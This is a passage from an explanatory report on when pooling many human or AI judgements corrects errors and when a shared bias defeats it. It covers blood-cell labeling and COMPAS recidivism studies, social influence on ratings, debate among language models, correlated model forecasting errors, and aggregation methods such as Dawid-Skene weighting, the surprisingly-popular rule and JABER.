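Condorcet's theorem doesn't guarantee that a large enough crowd of these reviewers will almost always be right, even though the average reviewer is right 75% of the time, because their errors are not independent over the whole set of comments. When one reviewer gets a comment wrong, the comment is more likely to be a misleading one, and the chance that the next reviewer gets it right drops from 75% to 66%. Errors are independent within each kind of comment, but on the misleading ones the reviewers are not right more than half the time, which the theorem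 also requires. Aksu proves more generally that a shared cause of error keeps the crowd's error rate above some fixed level, however large the crowd, exactly when that cause can push the voters' chance of being right below one half.

Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic but don't consider them all equally serious. Voters can differ in skill, for example, and a large group will still converge on the truth if they are competent on average and err independently. The serious problem is with items that people of ordinary skill usually get wrong.

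### Two experiments with blood cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found both effects in data from two older experiments. University students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Three specialists in blood disease had supplied the correct answers for the 300 images, half of which showed cancerous cells. The students practiced with feedback and then worked without it. Before each block of images, the experimenters told them what share of the cells would be cancerous.

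In the first experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. In the second, 57 students began with two balanced blocks. One group then did twelve blocks with 10% cancerous cells, and the other did twelve with 90%.

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare and to raise more false alarms when they are common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The students showed this effect in both experiments. To see whether voting would remove it, Epping and colleagues randomly drew one, three, five or seven students' answers to each image, took the majority answer, and repeated the draw 100 times.

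In nearly every condition, larger crowds missed fewer cancerous cells and raised fewer false alarms, even though the prevalence effect had biased all of the students in the same direction. Voting therefore helped despite a moderate shared bias. The exceptions were in the most lopsided blocks. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and larger crowds missed even more. When 90% were cancerous, larger crowds raised more false alarms.

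Epping and colleagues explain the rise with the three-voter formula, which predicts that voting increases errors once the typical voter is wrong more than half the time. The formula assumes that every student has the same chance of being right, and under that assumption seven votes would raise the miss rate only from 51.1% to about 52.4%. An average miss rate above one half doesn't guarantee a rise. If 95% of the students missed each cell in one fifth of the cancerous cells, and 40% missed each of the others, the average miss rate would also be 51%, but a large crowd's majority vote would miss only that fifth. The rise therefore suggests that many of the cancerous cells were each missed by most of the students.

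False alarms in the 10% blocks fell as the crowd grew. Because 90% of the cells in those blocks were harmless, overall accuracy could have improved even if the miss rate rose, as long as the false-alarm rate fell by more than a ninth of that rise.

The students' lean toward "harmless" was partly sensible, because someone who knows that one cell in ten is cancerous will make fewer mistakes overall by answering "harmless" when in doubt. But when seven students each allow for the rarity of cancer and then vote, that single piece of information is counted seven times. A hospital would also object to minimizing total mistakes, since that treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

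The experiments show that people can cross the halfway line in an ordinary labeling task with a familiar bias, but not how often trained staff would do so, because the participants were students taking part for course credit and no crowd had more than seven votes. Epping and colleagues later tested ways of correcting the effect in a field experiment on a medical labeling platform.

### Predicting who will reoffend

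Courts in several US states have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared its predictions with those of people recruited online. For each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 20 participants saw the defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Each participant judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right. A second set of participants also saw the defendants' race.

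Bansak (2018) reanalyzed the data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that individual participants were right between 38% and 80% of the time, with a mean of 62%. The majority vote in each group of 20 was right 67.0% of the time, or 66.5% when participants saw the defendants' race. COMPAS was right about 65.2% of the defendants.

Pooling helped, but much less than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. If 20 people each had a 62% chance of being right about every defendant and erred independently, their majority would be right about 86% of the time. A majority of three such people would be right 67.7% of the time, which is slightly better than the 20 participants did together.

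Some of that shortfall arose because a few lines of text aren't enough to tell who will reoffend. Even statistical models with the same information are right only about two-thirds of the time. The participants all lacked the same facts, as the calorie reviewers did, but they also used the available facts in similar ways. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, found that on average 80% of the 20 people agreed about a defendant. If people voted independently and were each right 62% of the time, average agreement would be less than two-thirds. The number of prior offenses influenced the participants' predictions most, followed by age.

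COMPAS scores depended mainly on the same two facts. The program and the pooled participants were both right about 49.0% of the defendants and both wrong about 18.9%. Tan and colleagues found nothing that distinguished the defendants both got wrong from the others. They also trained models to combine the two sets of predictions, but this gained very little, since adding a program to a crowd doesn't help much if both rely on the same evidence.

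Accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but the kinds of error were not. PBS's *Criminal Sentencing Algorithm No More Accurate Than Random People on the Internet* (2018) gives these rates:

| Error | Participants | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who did not reoffend, but whom the prediction flagged | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| White defendants who did not reoffend, but whom the prediction flagged | 27.2% | 25.4% |
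| Black defendants who reoffended, but whom the prediction cleared | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| White defendants who reoffended, but whom the prediction cleared | 40.3% | 47.9% |

The participants behind these figures had not seen anyone's race. Dressel explains in Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018) that Black people in the United States are more likely to have prior crimes on their record, so a prediction based on records puts more of them in the higher-risk groups. Every participant saw those records and most read them the same way, so a majority vote could not remove the gap. Seeing race made little further difference, moving the participants' pooled risk scores by about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, as Tan and colleagues estimate.

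Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues dispute that the gap is an error. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, they argue that unequal rates of rearrest will produce unequal error rates even if a prediction implies the same chance of rearrest in every group. Suppose there are two groups of 200 people, and in each group 70% of the people a program flags are rearrested, as are 30% of those it clears. If 120 people in the first group are rearrested and 80 in the second, the program must flag 150 people in the first and 50 in the second. It will then wrongly flag 45 of the 80 people in the first group who are not rearrested (56%), and 15 of the 120 in the second (12.5%).

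The objection is mathematically correct, so the table alone can't prove that the participants misjudged anyone. But the objection also relies on rearrest as the reference standard. Dressel and Farid had noted that police arrest Black people for drug offenses at nearly four times the rate for white people. If part of that difference comes from policing, the standard is biased, and a crowd that predicted rearrest perfectly would reproduce that bias.

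Other replies concerned accuracy. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the maker of COMPAS, disputed the study's description of the program as using 137 inputs. Holsinger and colleagues argued that the participants had unusual help because they were given a short list of facts that researchers already knew to be predictive, and feedback after every answer, which judges rarely get.

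Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested this with 645 new participants. Under conditions close to the original ones, they got nearly the same result: individuals were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. They then asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were rearrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how low the rate was.

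These are individual results, but pooling doesn't remove an overestimate that most people share. The blood-cell students made the opposite error and under-reported what was rare, so a developer can't tell from rarity alone whether a crowd will overestimate or underestimate something.

*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have cited the 2018 study to claim that risk instruments are no more accurate than lay people. Given Lin and colleagues' findings, that claim holds at most when case descriptions are short, feedback is frequent and the outcome is about as likely as not.

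### What a larger crowd does to confidence

When the bias stays the same and the noise shrinks, an average becomes more accurate, but its usual margin of error becomes less reliable. Analysts often report an average with a 95% margin of 1.96 × s/√n, which accounts only for noise. The following figures use the earlier example, with a bias of 6 and a noise standard deviation of 10, and assume that the noise follows a bell curve.

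| Reviewers | Expected squared error | 95% margin | Chance that the margin includes the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | ±19.6 | 91% |
| 4 | 61 | ±9.8 | 78% |
| 25 | 40 | ±3.9 | 15% |
| 100 | 37 | ±2.0 | under 0.01% |

The margin of error around a single reviewer's score happens to be wide enough to cover most of the bias. The average of 100 reviewers' scores is usually closer to the truth than one reviewer's score, but its margin of error is narrower and almost never contains the truth. Anyone who assumes the truth must lie within the margin would therefore be better calibrated with fewer reviewers.

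Votes create a similar problem. Suppose that eight out of ten reviewers answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the odds in favor of yes are (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11 to 1, where the exponent is the eight yes votes minus the two no votes. That makes yes 92% likely. If the question misleads people, so that each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, the same votes make no 92% likely. The developer sees an eight-to-two split in both cases, and a larger majority would strengthen whichever conclusion follows from the accuracy the developer assumed.

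Bansak measured this kind of overconfidence in the reoffending data by treating the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime as the crowd's estimate of the risk. Many of these estimates were close to 0% or 100%, and they matched actual reoffending rates poorly. Two statistical models given the same kinds of facts about the defendants produced far fewer extreme estimates and were better calibrated. The crowd's calibration seemed even worse when participants saw the defendants' race.

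Shared reasoning would produce such extremes. If 19 of 20 people predict that a defendant will reoffend because all 19 noticed the same long criminal record, their predictions rest on the same reason, and the 95% share reflects how many people found it persuasive. Asking 200 people instead of 20 would measure that share more precisely but would not bring it any closer to the defendant's actual risk.

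## When reviewers copy, discuss or share a source

Averaging works best when reviewers make mistakes independently. Often they don't, because they have seen one another's ratings, discussed an item or consulted the same source, such as a chatbot. Any of these can spread one mistake through a whole group. But contact between reviewers can also correct a bias they already share, which averaging independent judgements can't do, so keeping reviewers apart isn't always best.

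### Votes that everyone can see

On many websites, people see an item's current score before they rate it. A high score may mean that the item is good or that a few early votes attracted more of the same, and ordinary data can't separate the two. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a five-month experiment that separated them by randomly altering the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site where users vote on comments. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes the site as similar to Reddit.

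A positive vote from the researchers made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the comments' final ratings by 25%. Negative votes did not have the opposite effect, because users corrected them. The effect of the positive votes varied by topic and by whether a user was looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

Nobody knows the right score for a comment, but the experiment could still detect error. Comments with and without the extra vote were equally good on average, so the 25% gap between their final ratings must be an error. Later voters on any one comment lean the same way, so the error is a bias they share. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on how its first votes happened to fall.

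Comments that get an undeserved positive vote keep much of their advantage, while those that get an undeserved negative vote recover. The errors therefore don't cancel out across comments, and scores rise overall. A site could avoid this by hiding the score until a user has voted.

### Estimates passed between people

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied copying on questions with known answers. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 estimated six facts, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times, without talking, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers on two of the questions, saw the group's average on another two, and saw everyone's answers on the last two.

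When students could see other answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers, so someone who consulted the group and looked at that range would have been misled more often.

A little arithmetic explains how people can move closer together without the group getting closer to the truth. For any set of estimates:

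squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The five reviewers who couldn't see the oil in a 600-calorie meal estimated 430, 480, 510, 540 and 590 calories. Their average, 510, is 90 calories too low. Their average squared error is 11,020, of which 8,100 (90 squared) comes from the error in their average and 2,920 from the variance of their estimates. If each reviewer sees the average and moves halfway toward it, the estimates become 470, 495, 510, 525 and 550. The variance falls to 730 and the average squared error to 8,830, but the squared error of the group's average is still 8,100. The typical reviewer has improved a little, while the most accurate one has moved from 590 to 550. Anyone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust the second set of estimates more.

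The students in Zurich had a shared bias of this kind. Lorenz and colleagues summarized the students' answers with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous guesses. This mean was below the true value on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the general danger that people in a biased crowd move toward the more common values, so their answers cluster more tightly around a wrong value.

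Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more hopeful result in a larger experiment, which Becker (2018) describes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Each person answered three times. Some were in networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, while a control group revised their answers alone.

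In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the groups' estimates became more accurate even as individual answers converged. In centralized networks, where one person had far more connections than the rest, estimates were as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on which way the central person's answer moved the group's estimate.

Becker argues that the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect an improvement of the expected size. The group's error did fall slightly, mainly when students saw the average, so the two experiments conflict less than their titles imply.

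### Why exchange sometimes helps

Whether exchanging estimates reduces a shared bias depends largely on who changes their mind. Suppose the reviewer who wrote 590 knows that restaurants use a lot of oil and refuses to change that estimate, while the other four move halfway toward the group's average of 510. The average rises to 518. If the four keep moving halfway toward each new average, the group ends up near 590. If the reviewer who wrote 430 is the one who refuses to change, the first exchange lowers the average to 502, and the group ends up near 430.

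Becker's theory generalizes this. In a decentralized network, exchanging opinions makes the group more accurate if the people with the smallest errors also give the most weight to their own opinions. This is plausible when people have a fair idea of how much they know. If a misconception makes people confident, the condition would fail and the exchange would increase the bias.

Which number people see also matters. A few people guessed far too high, so the average first guess for the Swiss murders was 838, when the true figure was 198. Most guessed too low, and the median was 170. Showing students the high average therefore pulled their low estimates up toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues warn that errors may not offset each other this way on other questions.

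*Crowd control* reports a similar offset in experiments where people tended to underestimate large quantities. Participants gave more weight to others' estimates when those were higher than their own, which corrected part of the bias. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their experimental design.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralization as the key network property behind a crowd's accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the same network structure can help or harm accuracy depending on how the first estimates are distributed.

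A website that displays a running score is closer to the centralized case, because every later voter sees the score and the first few votes make up much of it at the start. Voters also aren't paid for accuracy, unlike the participants in Zurich. These conditions may be why visible votes did harm in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. But *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which went beyond small laboratory groups and collected more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, found that social influence led to herding, and a less accurate crowd, only in some instances.

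### Discussion among people and among models

Discussion lets people share reasons as well as numbers. The reviewer who wrote 590 can mention the oil, and the others can correct for it. But a majority can also talk someone out of a right answer.

Earlier experiments had found that when small groups of people talked and each group agreed on an estimate, the average of those estimates was more accurate than the average of many independent ones. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tried the same procedure with three small language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. Then one copy of each entered a simulated chat room, where they exchanged short messages until they agreed.

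In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph, first independently and then in groups of three that agreed on an answer. The average of the 12 group answers was closer to the truth than the average of the 36 independent estimates. Averaging 36 estimates removes most of the noise, so much of the remaining error was bias, and discussion reduced it. The improvement was modest. The average of a group's three independent estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the group's agreed answer by a factor of about 2.5.

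Discussion also beat averaging in the other three tasks:

- The models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which the conference had rejected. The reference standard was the conference's own decision, so any bias its reviewers shared counted as correct.
- They looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work. Discussion improved the score on 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage.
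- They forecast the 2026 football World Cup. The groups' forecasts were better than the independent average for 31 of 44 events.

Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in either of the tasks where the researchers tested this. In three of the four tasks, the best single model, answering alone, was more accurate than the mixed groups. This suggests that discussion worked partly by moving the group toward its better-informed member. A developer who knew which model was best could have used it alone, but the best model varied by task. Google's model was best at counting disks and forecasting football, and worst at the other two tasks.

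Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and models judge which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic was true. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The judges then read a debate in which two copies of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, each defended one of the statements.

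Reading the debate raised individual people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI advocate argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily have been chance. Other participants read the debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four. Reading the debate raised their accuracy too, though that result is less certain, and the discussion didn't raise it further.

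Voting did somewhat better. After the debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by people's stated confidence was right 65.3% of the time. But individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate and pooling added very little. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups. If that is the total, the weighted vote was right in two more groups than the majority vote.

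In the panels of language models, the researchers instructed some judges to hold the true belief and others to hold the false one, and one side always outnumbered the other by one judge. The table gives accuracy immediately before and after the discussion.

| Panel | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four people | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of one model, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
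| Seven copies of one model, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges drawn from different models, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The copies tended to side with the majority. In panels of three that were free to disagree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Across the panels of three copies, even a lone judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the correct one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8%.

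The comparison is imperfect because the mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting in mixed panels, so a simple vote might have helped those panels as much as discussion did. The false beliefs were artificial, and some judges may just have been following their instructions.

Both papers found that discussion doesn't help copies of one model but can help different models. The evidence for people is less consistent. The earlier gains came from estimation questions, where each member may know a different relevant fact. Carro and colleagues' participants had all just read the same debate, so they may have had little new to tell one another.

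### Models that make the same mistakes

Reviewers who never meet can still make the same mistakes if they all consult the same source. If a hundred annotators ask the same chatbot about a medicine, an error in its answers can end up in all hundred labels. Using several chatbots would help only if they made different mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasting errors of three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. By the formula for correlated errors, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Removing questions whose answers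 the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

Spiro compares this correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other work that didn't use these questions. The measure also counts unpredictability as shared error. Two forecasters who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance will make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, though neither is biased. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

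The average errors, which a correlation leaves out, are more direct evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

These models are now old, and forecasting differs from judging other people's text or a chatbot's answers. But models also share errors when they act as judges, as in the toxicity ratings of African American Vernacular English described earlier. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, expanding a panel of copies from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any rule.

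### Whether forecasters took over the models' errors

Spiro also tested whether AI models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the human crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. If forecasters had begun to copy chatbots, the crowd should have moved toward the models' answers.

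The crowd did move toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But this would also happen if the crowd and the models were both approaching the truth, so Spiro separated movement toward the eventual outcome from movement toward the models. After this adjustment, the crowd moved only an extra 0.2 points toward the models for every 10 points of difference between them, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

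This is weak evidence that no copying took place. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to them. The site combines forecasts by taking the median, which a few copiers would hardly change. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have formed a habit of consulting it. The models in the test did not exist yet, so their answers only stood in for what a chatbot would have told a forecaster at the time.

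A third analysis compared errors by subject. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" in similar subjects. Both were too high by 25 percentage points on technology questions. The correlation between their errors across five subjects was 0.87, and it fell to −0.28 for questions that closed after the launch. Spiro concludes that the models had learned biases people already held. With only five subjects, the first correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and the fall could well be due to chance, so this conclusion is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it is right, a person who checks an opinion with a chatbot may get the same mistake back and take it for confirmation.

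### Showing an AI's answer or collecting it separately

An organization can show an AI system's answer to a person, who then decides, or it can collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and combine them by a rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 10 existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest.

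In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The tree was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and was 4.45 points overall. Some datasets also included versions in which the AI explained its answer. The tree was more accurate than those in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three losses came from a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51.1% of the time on that task, so a second person was little better than chance at breaking ties.

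The difference comes from how each method handles disagreement:

| Situation | Share of all cases | Right decision with advice | Right decision with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right and the person is wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong and the person is right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first opinion, right or wrong. That protected them from bad advice but also led them to ignore good advice. When the AI was right, a second person sided with it much more often, because they had no first opinion to defend. The tree gained more than it lost because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

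However, the tree handles shared errors worse. It was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice when the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage on any kind of case where the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. An organization that used the tree could therefore become more accurate overall but do more harm to the people whose cases AI systems tend to misjudge.

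The figures also imply that the first person and the AI were both wrong in about 10% of all cases. The tree accepts those answers without consulting anyone else. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 7% of cases.

The tree also has the advantage of a second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, so comparing it with a vote among people is a fairer test of what the AI contributes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people in six datasets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

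Part of the explanation is that the AI was often more accurate than the people. But an AI slightly less accurate than a panel's members can still improve the panel if it makes different mistakes. Berger and colleagues show this by varying the correlations in a mathematical model. When people's answers correlate highly with one another but not with the AI's, the tree can beat a vote of three people even with a somewhat weaker AI. When the AI's answers also correlate highly with people's, the tree can no longer beat both the vote and the AI alone. An AI that estimated calories from the same photograph as the reviewers might also miss the oil, and the tree would then accept the low estimate at the first step.

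## Weighting reviewers and correcting them against known answers

An average or a majority vote counts every reviewer equally and uses their judgements without correction. If reviewers differ in skill, a developer can often do better by giving the accurate ones more weight, or by adjusting the scores of someone who always marks too high. Either way, the developer has to know how accurate each reviewer is. Some methods estimate this from how often reviewers agree. Others use known-answer items, which have a reference answer and are mixed into the ordinary work.

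### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The standard method without reference answers comes from medicine, where the observations in a patient's record contain errors and nobody may know the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The documentation of Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, sets out the procedure for labeling work. In outline, it goes like this:

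1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by taking the majority answer.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake, such as calling a harmless comment toxic.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, so that votes from reviewers with few errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

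Weighting reviewers handles individual faults well. A careless reviewer disagrees with everybody at random and so gets little weight. A reviewer who is too strict often calls harmless comments toxic but rarely calls toxic comments harmless, so the algorithm gives more weight to that person's "harmless" labels than to their "toxic" ones.

It does much worse when most reviewers share a fault. Suppose five reviewers label 20 comments. Ten are toxic, six are plainly harmless, and four are harmless but written in a dialect. Three reviewers misread the dialect as abusive and label all four of those comments toxic, while the two who know the dialect label them harmless. Each of the five also mislabels a different one of the other 16 comments.

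The majority answer is right on the 16 other comments and wrong on the four in dialect. Step 2 then compares each reviewer with that answer:

| | Each of the three who misread the dialect | Each of the two who know it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 15 of 20 (75%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Labels that match the majority | 19 of 20 (95%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The algorithm's accuracy ratings are exactly backwards. In step 3, it weighs three "toxic" votes from people it treats as 95% accurate against two "harmless" votes from people it treats as 75% accurate. If both labels were equally likely beforehand and each reviewer has a single error rate, the resulting odds that a dialect comment is toxic are (0.95/0.05)³ × (0.25/0.75)², or about 762 to 1, although the original vote was three to two. Another round changes no labels, so the procedure stops.

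With the reviewers' real accuracies, the same formula gives odds of about 13 to 1 that the comment is harmless. The error came from treating the majority's answers as the truth in step 2, not from the arithmetic in step 3. More comments of the same kinds would only increase the algorithm's confidence in its mistaken result.

Estimated weights can also be worse than no weights when reviewers share little bias. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 5,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. A plain majority vote beat a rule that weighted reviewers by their error rates, even though the researchers had estimated those rates from the true labels. They attributed this result to the reviewers already being reliable and to the difficulty of estimating error rates for people who label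 only a few comments each.

### The answer that is more popular than people expect

Sometimes a minority knows the right answer and also knows that most people get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to use what this minority knows about other people's answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

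Prelec and colleagues give the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) They explain that people who say yes are thinking of a large, famous city and expect almost everyone to agree, while people who say no expect to be in the minority. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 90% of people will, while 35% say no and predict on average that 70% of people will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%. Only 65% actually say yes, which is less than predicted, so the rule selects no.

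To see why the rule works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. It isn't, and 65% say yes. Someone unsure whether it is the capital should predict a figure between 65% and 90%. The actual figure is 65%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than the average prediction, and "no", the correct answer, gets more. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, which is more than predicted. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than predicted in both cases, whether or not the majority chooses it.

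Prelec and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about voters they consider reasonable, the rule finds the best answer, while choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail. MIT News reports that in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. These are relative reductions, so if a majority vote got 20 questions in 100 wrong, the rule would get about 16 wrong.

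The rule could correct the label on the dialect comments in the example above, but only if the reviewers in the minority also know that most people get it wrong. Suppose the three reviewers who say "toxic" each predict that 90% of people will agree, and the two who say "harmless" know that 70% of people misread such comments. The average prediction for "toxic" is 82% and the actual share is 60%, so the rule selects "harmless". If those two instead don't realize that others misread the dialect, and expect only 10% of people to say "toxic", the average prediction falls to 58% and the rule selects "toxic".

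The rule can also promote a false belief whose holders know they are unusual. Suppose 10% of people believe in a hoax and predict that 90% will reject it, while the other 90% predict that 98% will. The average prediction is about 97%, but only 90% reject it, so the hoax is more popular than predicted and the rule favors it. The rule fails here because it assumes that people hold beliefs because the evidence supports them, which a platform that collects votes can't enforce. And no voting rule can find an informed minority when nobody has the missing information, as with the calorie reviewers who couldn't see the oil.

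### Modeling the shared bias

A more direct approach treats a shared bias as one possible explanation of the votes. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) does this for quality control, where a platform must decide whether to accept an existing label. The platform can ask another person or model to check the label, get a new label, send the item to a more reliable judge for a final decision, or leave it unresolved. After each check, the system updates the probability of every combination of two unknowns: whether the label is right, and whether a bias is pushing the judges toward it.

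Suppose judges approve 73% of correct labels and 27% of incorrect ones, but a preference for long answers raises their approval of an incorrect label to 73% when the label favors the longer answer. If about 73% of checks approve a label, it may be correct and unaffected by the bias, or incorrect and helped by it. More checks of the same kind can't show which is true, because the approval rate would be the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues prove that, as checks accumulate, a method that treats them as independent will nevertheless assign the incorrect label a probability of being correct that approaches 100%.

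Their own method does not remove the uncertainty. Suppose the label had a 60% chance of being correct at the start and the bias had a 30% chance of being active. The explanation that the label is correct and the bias inactive has a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the explanation that the label is wrong and the bias active has a weight of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The probability that the label is correct settles at 0.42/0.54, or about 78%, however many checks the platform buys. To learn more, the platform needs a check that the bias affects differently.

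Yang and colleagues tried this on 40 factual claims, using language models as judges. They gave the judges a background account for each claim. Some accounts were misleading, so that the judges could make the same mistake. One false claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937, and it was initially labeled false. The background account gave the date as September 22, so both a check and a new label wrongly supported the claim. The system estimated a 0.756 probability that the new label was correct, but still sent the claim to a third model, which had not seen the account. That model looked up the evidence and restored the right label.

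JABER got all 40 claims right, and a version that ignored shared bias got 39 right. A simpler version that tracked the two probabilities separately, without the connection between them, also got all 40 right at slightly higher cost. A fixed order of checks that could stop early got all 40 right at the same cost as JABER. In simulations, the combined cost of checks and errors was 4.65% lower on average with JABER than with the simpler version, but the researchers generated the simulated judgements from JABER's own assumptions. When they lowered the penalties for errors and unresolved items in the test on real claims, JABER cost 19.33% more than the simpler version.

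The gains are therefore small, and most of the gain in the *Hobbit* case came from the independent source. The proofs about repeated checks are more useful. Yang and colleagues also found a dataset that comes close to their worst case. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, later model judges supported an incorrect first choice 68.5% of the time and a correct one 68.8% of the time, so their agreement gave almost no information about whether the first choice was correct.

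JABER requires someone to list the possible biases and estimate how strongly each affects each kind of check. Yang and colleagues did that for the factual claims by using 16 other claims whose correct labels they knew.

### Known answers in a medical labeling contest

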